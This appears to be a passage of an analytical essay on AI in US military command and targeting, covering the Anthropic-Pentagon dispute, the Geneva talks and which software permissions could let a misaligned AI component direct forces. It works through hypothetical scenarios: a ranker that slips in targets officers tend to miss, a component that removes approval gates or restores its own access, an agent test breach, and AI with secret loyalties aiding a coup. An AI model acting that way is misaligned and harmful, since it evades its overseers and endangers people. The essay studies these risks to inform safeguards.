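Targeting doctrine may also be changing. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relays a Western press report about an internal Pentagon document. According to this account, humans initiate actions under current rules, but the revised doctrine leaves room for later systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and its account is secondhand, so the exact wording is uncertain. The article also quotes a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs defending the revision as the product of several years of study.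 If the account is accurate, the planned change would allow AI to start the process in later systems, though a person might still approve the strike.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A company that supplies a model can also try to limit its military use by contract. Anthropic did so with Claude, which US defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

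Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare left plenty of room for Claude to make recommendations. Klare reported that MSS users had Claude list and rank targets during the war with Iran. The ban applied at a later stage, roughly where Directive 3000.09 begins to require senior review. But the directive lets the Pentagon build lethal autonomous weapons once the right officials approve, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Anthropic's terms would have ruled out some uses of Claude that the government considers lawful.

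On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, the day before the war began, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out.

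The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. No commander would want to make that call with missiles incoming. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

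Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that it had based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" would be too weak a limit.

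The restriction was purely contractual. The court found that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic therefore had no configuration permission, and it might never have learned if a unit had connected Claude to a weapon in breach of the terms. The same facts weaken the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could sabotage an operation. The Pentagon had used that claim to justify the designation but later largely abandoned it in court.

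Anthropic challenged the Pentagon under two laws in two courts, which have so far reached opposite results. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused the procurement law on which one designation was based. The court noted that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed that designation. It also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

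On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, two of the judges had focused on how unpredictable such models are. One called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern also applies to other companies' models, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than they were in this respect.

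Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast.

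A final win for Anthropic would protect a supplier from punishment for refusing a clause, but it wouldn't require the Pentagon to accept the supplier's terms. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A limit set by contract therefore works only while the Pentagon needs that supplier, or while all suppliers insist on the same limit.

### What Geneva agreed in November 2026

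International rules on autonomous weapons are still at an early stage. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva from November 16. Before the meeting, the chair of the relevant committee proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). More than 100 states wanted new law, but the convention works by consensus and Russia objected.

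On November 21, the UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) both report that the conference adopted no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Ziegler describes the outcome more mildly than Bot Mutiny, which calls it a collapse.

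The mandate concerns autonomous weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a person who decides. The boundary will depend on the definition states choose. Drafts from earlier expert talks described a combination of weapons and other technology that can select and engage a target without human intervention. An agent and the munition it commands could fit that description, but MSS would not if an officer approved each target, even if each approval took only seconds.

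## Which permission gives an AI component real authority over forces?

Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks concern who may lawfully decide to attack, and neither gives a program that right. A program could still move forces without it, as a forged order can move a battalion. The question is which permission would let an AI component, pursuing aims its commanders do not share, cause forces to act.

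A component could acquire such aims if its training produced a goal that its makers did not intend, an enemy tampered with it, or an insider told it to serve one faction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists the incident among recent cases of lost control. The incident did not involve military command software, but it makes the possibility of such aims hard to dismiss.

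Causing forces to act is different from stopping them. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of its product, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei replied that the exceptions Anthropic wanted covered broad areas of use and not operational decisions. Whoever is right about that, a refusal can't send a brigade anywhere. (A component that withheld warnings of an attack could get people killed, but it would not be commanding them.)

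### Five tests

Kempkey and colleagues distinguish three things a military might give a misaligned system: access to information, the power to issue commands, and the freedom to act without human approval. Five narrower tests make components easier to compare.

One test of whether a permission gives an AI component real authority is whether another party must approve its proposals before any forces move. This approval offers little protection if automation bias leads the approver to accept wrong proposals as readily as sound ones.

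Another is how many units a single act can reach. Paul Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that armies have teams, squads and platoons mainly because human cognition is limited, and that the dramatic change from AI will be in command and control. If each leader directs four people, an order to 10,000 soldiers passes through seven layers and about 3,300 leaders, any of whom may ask a question. An agent that sends orders straight to 10,000 drones bypasses all of these leaders.

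It also matters whether anyone can undo the act before it does harm, and whether the receiver checks the order against separate evidence. The fifth test is how long it takes to withdraw the permission. That includes noticing the problem, which may take much longer than disabling an account.

Three of these tests together give a simple estimate of how many false orders forces will carry out. If a component sends r false orders a minute, people take t minutes to notice and cut off its access, and receivers reject a share c of the orders, then forces carry out r × t × (1 − c) false orders. At two orders a minute for 15 minutes, crews that reject 80 percent would carry out 6 of the 30 orders, while machines that reject 10 percent would carry out 27. The estimate ignores how much harm each order does, so moving a camera counts the same as firing a missile.

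### Only a task produces an order

The simplest answer is that an AI component gains real authority over forces when it gets task permission. A drone's software will try to carry out a task as soon as it arrives, whereas a summary or a ranking is only information until somebody acts on it. This answer is also practical, because an administrator can list the accounts that can create tasks.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same line for Brazil's armed forces. Its agents would have different degrees of freedom in administrative, strategic, operational and tactical work. An administrative agent could compile logistics reports fairly independently, while a tactical agent could use live sensor data but could only raise alerts and make suggestions. A human would have to approve any recommendation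 that would affect operational or weapon systems. Agents would also accept instructions only from authenticated sources in the chain of command, and a full log would be kept.

The design is still a concept. Braga and colleagues propose testing a prototype in a simulated exercise to measure how often people overrule the agents, how long approval takes and how often attackers manage to plant instructions. They cite research in which attacks on poorly protected groups of agents succeeded up to 100 percent of the time. An authenticated source may still be unsafe if an attacker can impersonate a trusted agent.

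Task permission is too broad a test of real authority over forces in some cases, because it covers an agent that can only aim a camera. It is too narrow in others, because a component that may only publish tracks can trigger another program that sends tasks, which gives the component more effective permissions than it was granted.

The larger objection is that an order to a crew is only a request until the crew carries it out. A howitzer crew can telephone headquarters to check the order, and a pilot can decline to fire. The threshold therefore works best for uncrewed machines that accept tasks without human confirmation. Where people receive the orders, task permission lets a component send requests to forces in a commander's name, which is dangerous but does not give it the power to make them act.

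### When one program supplies nearly every option

Recommend permission may be enough to give an AI component real authority if one program supplies nearly all the options and officers routinely approve them. The admiral CSET quotes giving an assurance about human decisions also said that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Both can be true, but the speed makes the assurance harder to fulfill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that commanders increasingly use AI for broad tactical decisions, and that in combat their control can be "more theoretical than real".

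Two further arguments suggest that approval will become more routine over time. A 2024 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that systems dependent on human decisions will perform worse as sensors, autonomous machines and networks multiply, because the decisions will become faster and more complex. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, Joey Gagnard argues that if the military punishes a commander who ignored the AI and lost, others will learn to follow it blindly. Neither article offers measurements. A service could counter the effect Gagnard describes by also examining commanders who followed bad advice.

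A ranker with aims of its own could do more damage slowly than a tasking agent could in a burst. Suppose it proposes 300 targets a day, 15 of them wrong because of ordinary errors, and officers catch half the wrong ones. If the ranker adds three more wrong targets a day to serve its own aims, and officers catch half of these too, forces will strike 90 of the added targets in 60 days.

Someone counting rejections might eventually notice the extra ones. Officers would reject about 63 targets a week instead of 53, but the weekly count varies by chance by about 7 in either direction. After 60 days they would have rejected 540 instead of 450, a much larger difference than the 21 or so that chance would explain. This assumes that the normal error rate stays constant, which is unlikely in a war, and that the planted targets are as easy to catch as the accidental ones. A capable ranker could choose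 targets that its officers usually miss.

A ranker can steer a campaign this way, but only by making forces act in ways that look like what the commander already wants. It could move one militia's vehicles up the list, leave a launcher off it, or add a house with a false label. It could not get officers to approve a strike on their own headquarters or otherwise turn the force against its commanders.

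A second ranker from another company would weaken it further, especially by exposing omissions. If both programs rank the same tracks and only one leaves out a launcher, an officer can ask why. The Air Force's DASH experiments gave several companies' tools the same problems, so this kind of comparison is feasible. But two rankers that take their labels from the same detector will still share its mistakes.

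### The permission that creates the others

Supporters of a third answer say that configuration permission matters most. A false order affects one unit once, but if a component removes the approval stage for launchers, every later order to a launcher skips approval until somebody reverses the change.

Configuration permission can also change the answers to the tests. Its holder could remove the need for consent, add units to an account, turn off the alert that would expose the change, or create a spare account to use after administrators disable the first. No other permission allows all of this. Braga and colleagues propose four levels that restrict what agents may read and do, but none covers who may alter the approval gate.

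An AI component can influence a configuration without holding this permission by writing code that people then install. According to Fine Day Radio, MSS contains prompts and workflows that developers built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. After the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products, Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild some of the software, and some staff delayed the change while still creating workflows with the banned tool. There is no suggestion that Claude put anything harmful into these workflows. But a tool that writes approval workflows can affect many later decisions, even after the headquarters has removed it. The person who installs its code may also check it only briefly, as an approver may do after reviewing dozens of targets in a day.

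Configuration permission can't move forces by itself, however. After an approval stage is removed, someone or something must still send an order. The holder also can't change a gun crew's training or arm an unarmed drone. In a force that uses several companies' products, an administrator of one product may have no rights over the others. NGC2's many vendors make it hard to secure, but they also mean that no single setting controls the whole system.

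If raising a component's permissions requires a second person's signature, the component still needs consent, but it comes from an administrator who may know little about targeting.

### Soldiers obey people

Skeptics answer that no software permission gives a component real authority, because soldiers obey commanders they recognize and a headquarters can cut off a program that misbehaves. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, argues more broadly in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that AI's commercial success may be a poor guide to its performance in combat. Companies operate under the rule of law, while war is rare, unpredictable and anarchic.

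Staffs have since used MSS in a large war, which answers some doubts about whether such tools are useful. Lindsay's point still applies to authority over forces, because to take over a force, a component would have to predict how battalion commanders respond to strange orders, and it would have very few examples to learn from.

Army doctrine offers some protection here. Adam Ropelewski explains in an article for the Modern War Institute that mission command, the US Army's approach to leadership, relies on mutual trust, shared understanding and the commander's intent, so that subordinates can act when orders are late or incomplete. An officer who knows why the division is in the valley is more likely to question an order to leave it. But the doctrine also teaches officers to act quickly on short instructions, and a component that had read the commander's plans could write orders that fit the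 intent.

The skeptics have a better case on nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are adopting AI rapidly but not for nuclear decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a launch, and the codes and crews behind that rule would stop a false order. But neither the rule nor those safeguards would prevent a mistaken AI summary of radar warnings from influencing the chairman.

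Obedience can also help a false order succeed. Smith (2025), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, disputes Graham Parsons's view that officers may sometimes need to resist even lawful orders from elected leaders. Their dispute concerns orders whose source nobody doubts. In command software, however, a soldier sees a name, a format and a login that the system has accepted. If a component sends a task from the general's account, a well-disciplined soldier has every reason to obey it, and a drone has no concept of a general.

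The Pentagon's removal of Claude after Trump's order of February 27 is the one large public test of the claim that a headquarters can simply cut off access. In March, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, and the magazine wrote that the swap itself takes minutes (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that Claude worked there more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent and had no connection to effectors.

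The Marine Corps responded quickly, and a colonel said on March 20 that it would not use Claude in MSS, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. The Air Force Times reported that some users elsewhere were stalling and others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. One contractor said that recertifying systems could take months. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the classified work was still moving to other models in mid-September.

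The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, according to a BBC report that Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was 220 days after Trump's order. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because several systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

This phase-out was planned, so it can't show how fast the Pentagon would act in an emergency. An administrator who caught a component sending false orders could disable its account without waiting for a replacement. The 220 days measure how long a large organization takes to stop depending on a tool that many of its people like. Removing Claude was hard even though it could not send orders to weapons. A corps commander whose targeting cell has shrunk to 20 people can turn off the ranker in a minute but can't rebuild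 the old staff the same day, so may decide to leave it on during a battle.

Replacing a component also creates new risks. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while the new model made different ones.

### Five components compared

The table applies the tests to five components. E marks entries based on evidence, such as product documents, reported use or experiments, and R marks entries based on reasoning.

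| Component | Must another party consent? | How many units can it reach? | Can anyone undo the act? | Does the receiver check it? | How fast can people withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only summarizer | Yes, a reader has to act on the summary (E) | None directly, but every reader's unit indirectly (R) | Yes, until a reader acts (R) | A reader can open the sources, given time (R) | Access in minutes; reliance took 220 days for Claude (E) |
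| Sole target ranker for a corps | Yes, but approval can become routine (E) | All the corps' fires (R) | Until launch (R) | The approver and crew may see only the ranker's evidence (R) | Minutes to turn off, much longer to replace the work (R) |
| Sensor-tasking agent | No, if its builder turns confirmation off (E) | Every sensor its account can task (E) | Mostly, but not the missed observations (R) | Often only the device's software does (E) | Minutes, once somebody notices (R) |
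| Fires-tasking agent with pilot release | Yes, the pilot releases the missile (E) | One aircraft per order, but many orders (R) | Until release, with most missiles (R) | The pilot may not see the target (R) | Minutes, but not for missiles in flight (R) |
| Component that can edit workflows | Only if a change needs a second signature (R) | Everyone who uses the workflow (R) | The setting yes, but not strikes already made (R) | Receivers see an ordinary order (R) | Slow, if it can restore its own access (R) |

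The evidence varies in quality. The entry on pilot release comes from what a Palantir representative told Rozouvan about one example. The entry on routine approval comes mostly from experiments with doctors, students and members of the public. The entries for the sensor agent describe products that companies sell to many customers. Every entry for the component that edits workflows is an inference.

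By these tests, the fires-tasking agent has the most lethal permission but less freedom than the sensor-tasking agent. It needs a pilot for each missile, while the sensor-tasking agent can move drones without asking anyone. But if the pilot knows only what the fires-tasking agent sent, that agent comes close to commanding the missile.

The four answers therefore apply to different forces. In a force of crewed weapons, the sole ranker probably has more influence than a tasking agent, because people will question strange orders sooner than a plausible list. As uncrewed weapons replace crews, task permission becomes the more dangerous of the two. Configuration permission deserves the tightest control in both kinds of force, because it can quickly turn the ranker into a tasking agent. Its power still depends on what is connected to the network, so a bad administrator is less of a threat to a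 headquarters with no armed machines on its network than to one with a thousand.

### A burst of orders and lasting command

A component with the right permissions might send false orders for 15 minutes. That could start a war or kill hundreds of people, but it would not put the component in command. Once people discovered the false orders, they would disable accounts, call units by telephone and tell crews to ignore the screens.

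A false message sent through an official channel can go uncorrected for a long time. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert to people's phones warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, even though officials knew almost at once that the alert was wrong and nobody was trying to stop them from correcting it. A loitering munition could find and hit a target in much less time.

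Lasting command would take much more. People would have to keep obeying after their real commanders objected. Units would need fuel, ammunition, food and repairs, which would require further orders to the people who provide them. The component's messages would also have to still look legitimate while the real commanders sent contrary ones.

The French generals' revolt in Algeria shows how hard it is to turn soldiers against their government, even for commanders they know. On April 22, 1961, four retired generals seized Algiers with the support of parachute regiments. President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops on radio and television the next day. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to follow the plotters, and the revolt collapsed within days. The generals had reputations, loyal units and a cause that many officers shared. An AI component would start with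 none of these, though it might be better at imitating the voice of a legitimate leader.

Each further act of cooperation a component needs gives someone another chance to object. If it needed 30 people to accept separate orders over a month, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of not questioning theirs, the chance that nobody questioned an order would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If they all trusted the same forged message from the joint force commander, the chance could be much closer to 90 percent. The 4 percent figure is more realistic when headquarters keep a separate way to confirm orders, such as paper codes or a direct telephone line.

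Supplies are a longer-lasting obstacle. The forum essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* presents a scenario in which AI systems take over the world, and concludes that automating the economy would be the hard part because the systems would need human workers until machines did the manual work. The essay offers no evidence about command software, but its point also applies on a smaller scale. A component might order every howitzer in a division to fire, but it couldn't make truck drivers bring more shells the next day.

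These obstacles would be lower in a country that had already handed much of its administration to AI. Kempkey and colleagues think the danger is greatest in fragile states during long wars, where AI may replace scarce officers and officials. Even if outsiders noticed that a system was out of control, there might be nobody with the undisputed jurisdiction, physical access or security to shut it down. The researchers call this the most speculative part of their work, and acknowledge that AI could instead strengthen weak institutions by improving records and reducing corruption.

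A component would also gain authority over forces much more easily with a human ally. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials could remove this need. They described three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with built-in secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson discussed the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starting with how people stage coups without AI.

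Their argument concerns AI that could replace much of an army and a civil service, which would be far more capable than a program that ranks launchers. But it shows a gap in the skeptics' case. If soldiers obey commanders they recognize, a president or general who uses AI to seize power already has the recognition that an AI component lacks. The component supplies the staff work, and perhaps the drones, that officers would refuse to provide.

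Such a leader would also depend heavily on the component. To avoid relying on officers who might refuse orders, the leader would have to remove many of the people who could check the AI's actions. If the component had aims of its own, its orders would then carry recognized authority, and fewer people could withdraw its permissions.
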